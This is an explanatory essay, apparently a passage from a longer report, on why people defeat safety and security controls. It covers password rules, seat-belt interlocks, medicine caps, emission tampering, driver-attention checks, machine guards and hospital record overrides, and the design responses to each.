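Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and half said they used a series of linked passwords, such as a name followed by 1, then 2, then 3. Everyone who answered those questions said yes, and the other half of the sample left them blank, so the true figures could be higher. One employee said he had to write his password down because the company made him change it every month. Linked passwords did not help much, since people mixed them up and wrote those down too.

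Both firms had password rules that did not suit the way people worked. The technology company issued individual passwords for group work, but its staff wanted shared ones. The construction firm's policy called for group passwords even for personal information such as email, and its staff firmly rejected that policy.

Adams and Sasse also found that most users cared about security when they could see a need for it. At the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, staff protected their own passwords very well. This is good evidence that users are not simply lazy. However, one man used his colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that they would get the blame if anything went wrong.

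The study relied on what people said about their habits and did not measure how many break-ins those habits caused, but later interviews support its explanation. *Comply or die is dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) analysed interviews with 126 employees and found that they broke security rules mainly because they thought the rules conflicted with productive work.

### The compliance budget

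A reasonable rule can still fail because staff are already following too many others. Drawing on 17 interviews in two companies, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham argued in *The Compliance Budget* (2008) that staff have a limited budget for security effort. Each new demand uses up part of that budget, and compliance falls once it runs out.

Suppose a clerk will put up with 15 minutes of security work a day. Logging in takes six minutes, encrypting files takes five and checking suspicious emails takes three, leaving one minute to spare. The employer then introduces an automatic log-off that takes another four minutes, putting the clerk three minutes over the limit. The clerk can't skip the log-off, so will probably stop encrypting files. The log-off would appear to be a success because everyone complied with it, even though files were now less protected.

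Only the burdens that staff perceive matter. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on the idea, lists mental effort, delays and interference with the main task among them. A two-minute delay will presumably feel longer to a nurse with a patient waiting than to someone reading email.

The idea also exposes a gap in methods such as IFA's matrix for machines, which considers one task at a time. If the budget is real, the incentive to defeat one safeguard depends partly on how much effort all the others take.

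The theory's weakness is that nobody can observe the budget directly, so any lapse can be explained afterward by saying the budget must have run out. An employer could test the theory properly by giving some randomly chosen staff an extra security task and seeing whether they became less careful about an unrelated rule. Seventeen interviews are a reasonable basis for proposing the theory, but they cannot settle whether it is true.

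### Herley's calculation

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that ordinary internet users can be entirely rational in ignoring security advice. One of his main examples was phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to steal passwords. Security experts told people to protect themselves by reading web addresses carefully.

Herley compared the time that phishing costs with the time it takes to follow this advice:

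1. Phishing catches about 0.37 per cent of users each year. Suppose each victim spends 10 hours, or 600 minutes, sorting out the problem.
2. Averaged over all users, that is 0.0037 × 600 = 2.22 minutes per person per year.
3. Suppose reading web addresses takes a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year.
4. The advice therefore costs 365 ÷ 2.22, or about 164 times as much time as phishing itself, even if it stops every attack.

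To break even, the advice could take no more than about a third of a second a day.

He also valued the time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. About 180 million adults were online in the United States, so one hour from each of them was worth $2.6 billion. A minute a day from each came to $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the time that victims spent recovering. Phishers stole at most $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, and banks usually bore the loss.

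The 10 hours and the daily minute are assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. If phishing caught ten times as many people and each lost 100 hours, the loss averaged over all users would be 222 minutes a year, still less than the 365 minutes that a minute a day adds up to.

Herley thought much security advice was beneficial, and he added a note that nobody should read his paper as encouragement to ignore security policies. He complained that experts treated users' time as free and compared their advice with the worst thing that could happen, while users care about what usually happens.

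### When one person's shortcut exposes everyone

The main objection to Herley's argument is that the person who takes a shortcut may not be the one harmed by it. *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, by Liu, Wang and Camp, describes trusted employees who mean no harm but are careless about security, which lets an outsider use their access to attack the organisation. The paper was not a response to Herley, but its point limits how far his argument applies at work.

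In a hypothetical hospital with 5,000 staff, a security rule takes each person one minute a day, or about 3.7 hours over a year of 220 working days. Each person who ignores the rule has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of letting in an attacker, and an attack would take up 10 hours of every staff member's time.

- For the employee, the expected cost of ignoring the rule is 10 hours ÷ 10,000, or 3.6 seconds a year. Saving 3.7 hours is clearly worth it.
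- For the hospital as a whole, the expected cost of that one employee's shortcut is 5,000 × 10 hours ÷ 10,000, or 5 hours a year. The rule is worth following.

If everybody ignored the rule, the hospital would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one such attack each year.

The reply justifies only some rules, however. If this one took two minutes a day, it would take more than 7 hours per person to prevent 5 hours of harm, and the hospital would be better off without it. Those minutes may also come out of nurses' time with patients, so following a rule can harm other people too. Security experts should still count the time and effort their rules take, as Herley argues, but they need to include everyone who benefits.

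### The rule that changed: regular password changes

For years, many organisations made staff change their passwords every month or every few months to limit the damage if someone had stolen a password without anyone noticing.

Herley pointed out that changing a password helps only if the change happens after the theft and before the thief uses the password. If staff change their passwords every 90 days, and a thief steals one on a random day and uses it within 24 hours, the change will come in time to stop him in only about one in 90 thefts. Adams and Sasse had already found that frequent changes led people to choose weaker passwords and write them down. In its answers to questions about the previous edition of its guidelines, NIST added that people tend to make small, predictable changes, such as "Winter7" to "Winter8", so an attacker who knows an old password can try the same changes.

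Neither Adams and Sasse nor Herley compared break-in rates, so their work doesn't show directly that organisations with regular password changes suffer more break-ins. Regular changes also have at least one benefit, since they lock out former colleagues who know a shared password. But an organisation could change that password when someone leaves, so the benefit seems small for a rule that affects every user.

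The previous edition of NIST's SP 800-63B only advised organisations against requiring regular password changes. Under Revision 4, which NIST published in July 2025, organisations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", but they must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

Under NIST's rules, organisations may no longer require a mixture of letters, digits and symbols in passwords. But a password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only proof of identity, or eight if the user must also provide a second proof. Organisations must reject passwords on a list of common or stolen ones. They must also allow password managers, so software can do much of the remembering that users once had to do.

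NIST writes these guidelines for US federal agencies, so a private hospital or office can keep its old policy. Some may do so because they mistakenly think NIST still recommends regular password changes. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with believed this, though that is only one man's experience.

### Do staff still work around these controls?

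*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of qualitative studies, reports much the same problems in hospitals: missing or unusable barcodes, interruptions, and scanning procedures that do not fit the work. It also reports that some staff saved time compared with the old paper system.

Hospital managers, like factory managers, sometimes tolerate workarounds. In *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), nurses said that managers tacitly expected them to break policy in some situations and "turned a blind eye" when they did. The nurses also believed that the organisation would not support them if something went wrong, which would leave them with most of the risk while managers benefited from the shortcut.

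These studies show that workarounds continue, but not whether they have become more or less common, because qualitative research is better at explaining why people do something than at measuring how often they do it. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), observers visited four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016, disguised the purpose of their visits, and recorded whether nurses used at least one workaround each time they gave a medicine. Repeating those observations at the same hospitals would show the trend much better than more interviews would.

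*Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* (2026), an article for the specialists who run heart-lung machines during surgery, still takes the older view that end users are often the weakest link in security. But it also says that burnout, distraction, fatigue and overfull inboxes make staff worse at spotting phishing. More training will not do much about these problems, and adding another security task could make them worse.

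## What happens when the locked control is on a consumer's own car or medicine?

Nurses and machine operators defeat controls on somebody else's equipment, but drivers own their cars and parents own their aspirin bottles. No manager or inspector is therefore watching, and it is less obvious that an owner who defeats a control is acting without authority. Owners can also switch to another product or ask their elected representatives to abolish the control, which a machinist usually cannot do.

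### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

Before 1972, when belts were available, only about a fifth of people in American cars fastened the lap belt and one in twenty fastened the shoulder belt (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975, *Safety Belt Interlock System*, a survey for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration). The agency, known as NHTSA, regulates car safety. It first required a warning light and buzzer, which drivers defeated by leaving the belt permanently fastened. It therefore required cars built after 15 August 1973 to have an interlock, which prevented the engine from starting unless the people in front sat down and then fastened their belts.

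NHTSA had some warning of the trouble before the rule took effect. Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes an earlier trial in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars with no reminder, about half of trips with a buzzer and 56 per cent with the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

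Westefeld and Phillips sent observers to street junctions in 19 metropolitan areas to record who was wearing a seat belt. The observers also noted licence numbers so that each car's age could be confirmed from state records.

| Share of drivers and front passengers, 1974 | February | May | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 cars, lap and shoulder belt | 64% | 53% | 47% | 41% |
| 1974 cars, any belt | 76% | 67% | 66% | 51% |
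| 1973 cars, lap and shoulder belt | 3% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 1973 cars, any belt | 27% | 24% | 28% | 28% |

The figures for lap and shoulder belts overstate the interlock's effect, because the 1974 cars also had a new belt that permanently joined the two. Use of any belt is a fairer comparison, and in October it was still higher with the interlock (51 per cent) than with the buzzer (28 per cent).

Telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars help explain the decline during the year. A third said that someone had disabled the interlock, usually by disconnecting a sensor, and another 13 per cent said they tricked it. Thirty per cent of people who had owned the car for six months or less reported a disabled interlock, compared with 40 per cent of those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months. A further 23 per cent of drivers wanted to disable theirs but had not. Nearly nine in ten of these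 said they had never got around to it, and only 2 per cent mentioned the law.

Drivers complained most often that belts were inconvenient and uncomfortable, and many thought them unnecessary on short trips. Westefeld and Phillips also built a discomfort index from five complaints. Among drivers with no complaints, 72 per cent wore both belts, compared with 7 per cent of those with three or more. The researchers took this as a clear sign that more comfortable belts would raise use. They are probably right, but the index exaggerates the link because one of the five complaints was having bypassed the interlock because of discomfort, and drivers who reported this were already likely to be non-users.

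The interlock also caused problems for drivers who obeyed it. Nine per cent of drivers said their car had failed to start with the belt fastened. Among those who usually wore both belts, 41 per cent had an unfavourable impression of the system.

Half-defeated as it was, the interlock may have saved lives. According to the Transportation Research Board, belts reduce the risk of death in a crash by about 45 per cent for people in the front seats of cars. If that applied to every belt the observers counted, raising use from 28 to 51 per cent would change the death rate by a factor of

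(1 − 0.45 × 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.45 × 0.28) ≈ 0.88,

a reduction of about 12 per cent. The true effect was probably smaller, since some people wore only the lap belt and the drivers whom the interlock failed to persuade may have been the likeliest to crash.

On 27 October 1974, about fourteen months after the rule took effect, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or buzzers lasting more than eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board lists political action alongside disabling as a way for motorists to defeat a technology. Political action is much more thorough because it removes the control for everyone, including people willing to keep it. In the 1975 survey, 39 per cent of drivers had a working interlock and did not want to disable it.

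The replacement, a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds, had almost no effect on belt use. In a study of rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1 per cent of drivers with this reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those with no reminder. Congress did not relax its ban until 2012.

Belt use rose anyway, from about 14 per cent in 1984 to about 75 per cent by 2002, mainly because states passed laws requiring belts and the police enforced them. Yet in a 1978 survey, Americans had preferred automatic protection such as air bags, by two to one, to any policy that forced people to buckle up, whether by interlock or by law. A law may have been easier to accept than an interlock because it didn't stop anyone from starting the car.

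### Did child-resistant caps make parents careless?

In 1972 the US government required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines, which adults can also find awkward to open. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that parents could undo the benefit by leaving the caps off, or by feeling safe enough to leave medicines within a child's reach.

An invented example shows how large the first effect would have to be. Suppose a child who finds an ordinary closed bottle gets into it 10 per cent of the time. With a child-resistant cap the figure is 1 per cent, and with no cap it is 50 per cent. If a share *x* of parents react to the new cap by leaving it off, the average chance is

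0.5*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*).

This equals the old 10 per cent when *x* is about 18 per cent. If 10 per cent of parents leave the cap off, poisonings fall by about two-fifths. If 30 per cent do, poisonings rise by more than half, even though the cap works as promised.

Viscusi thought that behaviour had cancelled out the gain from safety caps. In a follow-up paper, *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he reported no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with the caps, a result he called surprising. He attributed this partly to parents leaving caps off. He also found more poisonings from related products that had no safety caps.

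Other figures look much better for the caps. CDC, the US public health agency, published estimates of emergency-room visits by children under five who had swallowed something harmful:

| | 1974 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Products that required the caps | 48,000 (2.9 per 1,000 children) | 34,000 (2.0 per 1,000) |
| Products that did not | 51,000 (3.2 per 1,000) | 56,000 (3.3 per 1,000) |

Viscusi's theory predicts the rise in the second row, but the rise is small. Even if careless parents caused all of it, then per child, the increase would have offset only about a ninth of the fall in the first row.

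Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) later estimated that the caps had cut child deaths from aspirin and oral prescription medicines by up to 45 per cent and prevented about 700 deaths since the early 1970s. The agency was evaluating its own rules, and the estimate depends on a projection of how many children would have died without them.

The disagreement is mainly about that projection. If poisonings were already falling before 1972, a further fall afterwards does not prove that the caps worked, so Viscusi looked for a change in the trend. The emergency-room figures cannot show whether the trend changed because they start two years after the first rule. The CPSC did compare deaths with a projection and still found a large benefit. Some parents do leave the caps off, but the lulling effect can be real and still be smaller than the benefit, and on balance the caps probably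 save lives.

### OxyContin and the move to heroin

OxyContin is a prescription opioid painkiller that many Americans misused. In 2010, a version designed to be harder to misuse replaced the original. Some people who had been misusing the pill then turned to illegal drugs. Moving to another product or route after a safeguard blocks the first is called displacement. Like the operator who gave up on the saw and cut by hand, someone who switches to heroin leaves the safeguard intact but may be in more danger than before.

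Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tried to measure the displacement by comparing states, because heroin deaths were rising nationally after 2010 and a simple before-and-after comparison would prove little. They found that heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, as would be expected if the reformulation pushed people towards heroin.

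To simplify the argument with invented numbers, suppose 3 per cent of people in one state and 1 per cent in another misused OxyContin before 2010. Heroin deaths then rise by 3 per 100,000 people in the first state and by 1 per 100,000 in the second.

1. The first state had 2 percentage points more misuse and 2 more additional deaths per 100,000, so each point of misuse goes with one extra death.
2. Extending the line down to a state with no misuse gives a rise of zero.
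3. The reformulation therefore appears to explain the whole increase in both states.

If the second state's deaths had risen by 2 instead of 1, each additional point of misuse would be associated with only half an additional death. Deaths would have risen by 1.5 in a state with no misuse, so something other than misuse would explain half the increase in the first state and three-quarters of it in the second.

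The method's main weakness is that something else may have happened around 2010 in the same states. If heroin dealers expanded into places with many opioid users then, the estimate of the pill's effect would include the effect of that expansion. The third step also works only if the relationship holds in states with very little misuse, where there are few cases to check it against.

The published paper concludes that the heroin epidemic was "largely due to the reformulation". In the working-paper version, Alpert and colleagues attributed "a substantial share" of the increase in heroin deaths to it, a safer reading of this kind of evidence. They also reported in that version less evidence that total opioid deaths had fallen in the states with the most misuse, possibly because people had moved to other opioids, including fentanyl. Other researchers who made similar comparisons also found that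 in the short term the reformulation mostly changed which opioids killed people.

The best argument for the new pill is that it is harder to misuse, so it might keep people who had not yet started from becoming dependent. That benefit would take years to appear. Overdose deaths kept rising, so any such benefit is hard to see in the national totals. A regulator who counted only misuse of OxyContin would have missed most of the harm.

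### Diesel trucks without their emission controls

Modern diesel engines have filters that trap soot and catalysts that break down nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. Some owners pay to have this equipment removed, or to have software changed so that the engine runs without it. Nearly everyone who breathes the exhaust is a stranger to them. The owners want better mileage, more power or a different look, according to The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*. Many also blame the equipment for breakdowns.

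Enforcement staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in a decade, about 15 per cent of those originally certified with them (EPA 2020). Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of NOx, roughly one ton each, and an extra 5,000 tons of soot and other particles. According to the report, as quoted by Green Car Reports, the effect on air quality equals adding more than 9 million compliant pickups to the roads. That is about 16 compliant pickups for each altered truck.

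EPA built the estimate from sales records, inspections and interviews in its own investigations. The estimate covers only the cases that investigators pursued, so it is better read as a minimum. The report says that it does not measure how common tampering is. In a podcast, EPA (2023) acknowledged that "no one really knows" the true extent of tampering and suggested that it could affect as many as 40 per cent of all diesel trucks.

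Federal law prohibits making, selling or fitting parts that defeat emission controls. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) reports that EPA completed 189 cases, only 17 of them criminal, in a campaign from 2020 to 2023, with penalties of more than $61 million. Manufacturers have faced claims too. *Feds Won't Pursue Criminal Charges Against Tuners for OBDII Tampering Anymore* (Jacobs, 2026) notes that Cummins had to pay $1.7 billion in a 2024 settlement after the government accused it of building defeat devices into the engines of Ram pickups.

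In January 2026 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with a vehicle's onboard diagnostic system. It began dismissing more than a dozen prosecutions. Tampering remains illegal, and civil penalties still apply.

### When the truck slows itself down

Heavy trucks also have a control that works like an interlock. Their catalysts need a liquid called diesel exhaust fluid. If the tank runs dry, or a sensor indicates that the fluid is bad, the truck's software cuts the engine's power, which truckers call a derate. This gives drivers a reason to buy the fluid even if they wouldn't buy it for the sake of clean air.

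The engineers who fought the Evans safety guard would have recognized the complaint about derates. FreightWaves' *The DEF Rules Changed This Week* (2026) explains that the fluid sensors often fail or mistake good fluid for bad, so a truck can lose power even when its owner has done everything right. Land Line's *EPA doubles down on DEF overhaul, demands data from manufacturers* quotes a truckers' representative, Lewie Pugh, who told EPA in 2022 that he had repeatedly replaced his truck's soot-filter system at $6,000 each time. The filter is separate from the fluid system, but when either fails, an owner-driver loses income while the truck is off the road.

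EPA responded in stages:

- In August 2025 it urged manufacturers to update the software on existing trucks to prevent sudden shutdowns.
- In March 2026 it dropped the requirement for the unreliable fluid sensor and told manufacturers to measure NOx in the exhaust instead.
- In July 2026 it proposed to end the derates altogether, as Wolfe (2026), in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, reported.

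The March change dealt with the false alarms and kept a check on the pollution itself, but the July proposal would remove the consequence of letting the tank run dry. An owner could then save the price of the fluid without losing anything.

Eight environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They calculated that if 2 per cent of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, NOx emissions between 2027 and 2055 would be up to 38 per cent higher, with between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths. They complained that EPA had not tried to measure the effect.

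The 2 per cent is an assumption, and the groups are campaigning against the rule. But their arithmetic roughly agrees with EPA's own figures for pickups. If 2 per cent of vehicles add 38 per cent to total emissions, each one must emit about 20 times the average. It is unclear how many owners would stop buying the fluid, but the record with pickups suggests the share could be well above 2 per cent.

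### Attention checks in driver assistance

Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) can steer and brake, but a human has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The car checks this, originally by sensing hands on the wheel and later also with a camera facing the driver. The check removes much of the system's appeal, because a driver who must watch the road cannot use the time for anything else.

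By 2018 a company was selling a $199 device that made a Tesla register hands on the wheel when there were none, and marketing it as a "nag reduction device". NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) announced that the agency had ordered the company to stop. The company had ten days to certify that it had ended all U.S. marketing, sales and distribution, according to Digital Trends' *NHTSA nixes Autopilot Buddy, a Tesla attention-detection cheating device* (2018). NHTSA could do this because it regulates vehicle equipment. Stopping one seller is also far easier than finding every driver who uses the device.

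That approach works less well when an ordinary object can defeat the control. Tesla switched on camera monitoring in China through a software update in October 2025. t3n's *Einfache Tricks* (2026) reports that offers of workarounds then boomed, including cheap objects that the camera misidentifies as an attentive driver. These objects serve the same purpose as a spare actuator on the saw.

*Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, August 2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, playing games or watching television while the car drives. Most people who defeat a safeguard have a reason to hide it, but these owners gain an audience by showing it. A matrix of time saved and effort spared would miss that incentive. The videos are also evidence against the owners, which ought to make them easier to penalise than an operator who can restore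 a guard in seconds.

Videos and shop listings show that some owners do this, but not how many. People who post are likely to be unusual, and a driver who glances at a phone between warnings will never appear in a news story. That milder behaviour could matter more in total if it is common. Recording the same ordinary drivers for several months, starting on the day they get the system, would give a better measure. The interlock survey supports recording for that long, because defeat was a third more common among people who had been owners for 15 to 18 months than among new owners. A driver also learns from each uneventful journey that watching the road seems unnecessary, much as the saw operator learned from each uneventful jam.

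### What separates the five cases

| Control | Who is harmed if it fails | Did the public accept it? | What could people turn to instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Mostly the person who defeats it | No, and Congress ended it | The same car with the interlock disabled |
| Child-resistant caps | Usually the owner's own child | Largely, though some parents leave them off | The same bottle left open |
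| Reformulated OxyContin | The person misusing it | Not really tested, since those who misused it had little political voice | Heroin and other opioids |
| Diesel emission controls | Strangers | Many truck owners objected, and the government is relaxing enforcement | The same truck without the equipment |
| Attention checks | The driver, passengers and other road users | Divided | Driving unassisted, which frees no time |

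The diesel case suggests that voters will not necessarily tolerate a lock more readily because it protects other people. A trucker whose engine loses power knows which rule to blame and has an association to complain for him, but someone whose asthma gets worse cannot trace it to a particular truck. The burden of the control falls on a group that notices it, while the benefits are spread over people who mostly do not notice them, so political pressure can run against the control even when the benefits are larger.

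False alarms seem to affect acceptance more than who the victim is. The two controls that provoked the strongest political reaction, the seat-belt interlock and the derate, both stopped or slowed vehicles whose owners had complied. A stiff medicine cap delays a parent by a few seconds but still opens. This is only a pattern in a few cases, which also differed in other ways. For example, the interlock was introduced when hardly anyone wore a seat belt.

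The alternative listed in the table's last column affects how to count the harm. If people keep using the same product with its control disabled, surveys of that product will find most of the harm, as they did with belts, but they will miss it if people switch to a different product. This is why the OxyContin figures were misleading, and the dispute over caps was partly about medicines that had no caps. Displacement is worst when the substitute is easy to get and more dangerous than the original. Of these five controls, only the reformulated pill clearly had such a substitute.

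## Which design responses reduce defeat?

A designer can make a safeguard harder to defeat or give people less reason to defeat it. For factory machines, ISO 14119 calls for reducing the reason first, then using locks to address any temptation that remains. Hospitals and process plants also rely on overrides for work that a safeguard would otherwise block.

### The order of work in ISO 14119

ISO published the current edition in 2024, and Europe adopted the same text in 2025. A contents list from DIN, the German standards institute, gives the title of its eighth clause as "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". In outline, the designer does three things:

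1. List the tasks people do on the machine and ask what they would gain in each by defeating the interlock. IFA's incentive matrix is one way to do this.
2. Remove the gain, by redesigning the machine or by adding an operating mode in which people can do the task safely.
3. If some reason for defeat remains, add measures that make it harder or easier to detect.

By 2007, ISO was advising that the effort put into these added measures should depend on how likely people are to attempt defeat and how dangerous defeat would be. According to Fortress Safety, which makes interlocks, ISO added requirements about the motive for defeat in 2023 to ISO 13849-1, its standard for safety-related control systems.

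The manufacturer of the saw described earlier could start by reducing jams, so that operators gain less from defeating the interlock. Suppose a better waste chute cuts jams from 20 a shift to five. At 70 seconds a jam, the time saved by defeating the interlock falls from about 23 minutes a shift to about 6. If a better brake also takes 40 seconds off the wait for the blade to stop, the operator saves only 30 seconds per jam, or 2.5 minutes a shift. Together, the two changes remove almost nine-tenths of the original gain.

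Sometimes a different safeguard suits the work better. *Protection against manipulation*, a guide from the automation company Pilz, gives the example of replacing a safety gate with a light grid, which stops the machine when something interrupts its beams but does not block the view. A light grid does not stop flying material, however, so it would be a poor replacement for the saw's housing.

Changes like these are cheapest before the machine is built. KANBrief warns that if the designer hasn't considered the operator's needs by then, any later measures can only be corrective. It adds that people defeat safeguards even on machines that offer a safe way to do every task, usually because the safe way is slow or blocks the view.

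### A safe mode for setting up and fault-finding

Some tasks, such as aligning a tool or diagnosing a fault, may require running the machine with its guard open. DGUV notes that operators have an incentive to defeat the safeguard if the machine has no adequate safe mode for this work.

The usual solution is a special mode in which the machine moves slowly, and only while the operator holds down a switch. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, sets four conditions for running a machine with a guard open or a protective device disabled. Selecting the mode must:

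- disable all other operating modes
- allow dangerous movements only while someone keeps holding a control
- allow them only in conditions of reduced risk, without one movement setting off the next
- prevent anyone from starting a dangerous movement by acting on a sensor, whether on purpose or by accident

If a machine cannot meet all four at once, selecting the mode has to activate other measures that make the working area safe.

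The slow speed and the held switch depend on each other. Suppose a machine's table moves at 500 millimetres a second in production and 10 in setting mode. An operator sees it approaching his other hand and lets go of the switch half a second later, and the table takes another tenth of a second to stop. In those 0.6 seconds it travels 6 millimetres in setting mode, but at production speed it would travel 300, too far for the switch alone to save his hand. Slow speed alone would not be enough either, because a slow table can still crush a trapped hand if nothing stops it.

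The setting mode lets the operator see what he is doing without defeating the interlock. It also gives him a reason to restore the protection afterwards, because the machine will not run at production speed until he leaves the setting mode, or in automatic mode until he closes the guard. A defeated interlock, by contrast, is easy to leave defeated, as often happened in the German cases. Like Ramsbottom's safety valve, the setting mode gives a person who misuses it less of what he wants, because he can't use it to produce more parts.

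A setting mode has limits. Some faults appear only at full speed, so the operator may still want to watch the machine in production, which requires a window or a camera. In half of the German cases, workers had defeated the safeguard for automatic running, which a setting mode would not directly address. Someone can also defeat the mode itself by fixing the switch in the held position.

The Machinery Regulation requires a mode selector that can be locked in each position, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. If only the supervisor has the key, an operator who needs a locked mode several times a shift has a new reason to defeat the interlock, or to borrow the key and keep it. The trained people who do the work should have access.

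### Making defeat harder

When people still have a reason to defeat a control, designers add obstacles. According to Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, the 2013 edition of the standard divided these obstacles into four areas. In practice, designers can use coded actuators, concealed mounting, fixings that are hard to undo, and control logic that detects implausible signals.

Coding helps prevent workers from defeating a switch with a borrowed or improvised actuator. An uncoded switch responds to anything that presses it or comes close enough in the right way. The number of possible codes matters most in workshops with many similar machines. If a workshop has 20 saws with randomly assigned codes, and there are nine possible codes, the most in ISO's low level, the chance that at least one of the other 19 actuators will work in a particular saw's switch is about 89 per cent. With 1,000 codes,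 the top of the medium level, the chance is about 2 per cent.

Coding does not help if the operator uses the door's own actuator or a spare with the same code. Some respondents to IFA's survey said that manufacturers had delivered machines with substitute actuators, and 21.3 per cent knew of manufacturers' employees defeating safeguards during commissioning or servicing.

Concealed mounting puts the switch where people cannot easily reach it, such as inside the frame or behind the open door. Rivets or welds can keep the actuator attached to the door. Fortress Safety reported that a draft of the current edition ruled out security screws, which need an unusual screwdriver. That seems sensible because anyone can buy the screwdriver. But a permanent fixing makes a broken switch slower to replace, and the firm has a strong incentive to bypass the switch while the machine stands idle.

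Some machines use a trapped key instead of an electrical switch on the door. Turning off the power releases a key, which opens the door. The door lock then holds the key until someone closes the door. The key cannot be in both locks at once, so the machine cannot run with the door open unless somebody has a duplicate. For this reason, a 2021 draft of the ISO standard had separate sections on the coding, retention and reproduction of keys. Some systems also release a personnel key, which a worker keeps while inside the danger zone so that nobody can start the machine.

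Control logic can detect a false signal by comparing it with other information. If the saw registers a jam and then resumes cutting, someone has probably opened the door. If the door switch registered no change, the control system can stop the saw or report a fault. It can also compare two switches on the same door, or require the operator to open and close the door at the start of each shift. However, some jams clear without anyone opening the door, and a system that stops the saw each time this happens will give operators a new reason to defeat it, as the unreliable alloy did in the Evans boiler guard.

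IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, recommends that designers first prevent defeat by accounting for possible incentives in the design. It considers changes to the product itself the most effective kind of measure. It also argues that designers should make defeat take a lot of time or materials even when the incentive is low, because they cannot rule defeat out.

### Breaking the glass on patient records

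Patients may need urgent treatment from someone who isn't on the list of people allowed to see their records, so many record systems have an emergency override known as "breaking the glass". The software company Patients Know Best describes one in its manual *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)*. The clinician selects a reason and sees a warning that the system will log the event. Access lasts until the clinician logs out. The system emails the patient, if registered, and sends the organisation's privacy officer a report of all such access.

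*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) examines what happened when a large hospital in Porto introduced a break-the-glass override for genetic reports. Portuguese law restricted these reports to a defined group of specialists. Before May 2009 the system let other staff open them anyway, but after that it showed them a warning and required a reason.

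| | Before (18 months) | After (44 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by authorised staff | 159 | 567 |
| Attempts by other staff | 842 | 5,608 |
| Other staff went ahead | 842 | 3,071 |
| Other staff gave up | 0 | 2,537 |
| Genetic reports available | 2,875 | 7,774 |

After the change, unauthorised staff stopped at the warning in 45 per cent of attempts. The number of attempts that went ahead still rose from about 47 to about 70 a month, but the hospital also had many more genetic reports. The monthly rate per available report fell by nearly half, though this comparison is rough because the number of reports was growing throughout.

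The 45 per cent figure probably overstates how many people changed their minds, because it counts attempts rather than people. The three people who used the override most also gave up often, and the researchers suspected that some users were closing the warning and trying again.

The logs also do not show how many of the overrides were justified. Staff chose urgency as the reason for 40 per cent of them and claimed to belong to the authorised group for 27 per cent. For the rest they wrote their own reasons, and in 525 cases a doctor wrote that they had ordered the test for their own patient. If those doctors were telling the truth, the problem lay more with the access list than with their behaviour.

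### How an exception becomes routine

After the change in Porto, 91 per cent of attempts to open a genetic report came from people outside the authorised group. One of them used the override 131 times over about four years, each time claiming to belong to the group. Apparently nobody added this person to the list or stopped the overrides.

Rostad and Edsberg found the same pattern in the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), they described the use of overrides as "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study in Norway in which 12,298 staff, about 45 per cent of users, had authorised their own access to roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

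Overrides on that scale are hard to supervise. If a privacy officer spent ten minutes checking each one, Porto's 70 a month would take about 12 hours. Checking one override for each of 50,000 records would take more than 8,000 hours, nearly five years of one person's work. Overrides would still be logged, but staff would soon learn that nobody was likely to read the entries.

A hospital can reduce overrides by giving routine access to people who routinely need it. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a 2009 doctoral thesis, concluded that access rules should follow the process of care, which is often unpredictable. Letting doctors open the results of tests they had ordered might have avoided up to 525 of Porto's 3,071 overrides, or 17 per cent. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues based the access rules at a Buenos Aires hospital on a qualitative study and asked for a justification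 only from users who fell outside those rules (*Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*).

Hospitals can also stop asking for an override where it adds little. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* advises them to put this barrier on an employee's own patient record only if the employee requests it. A warning that appears rarely is more likely to make someone stop and think.

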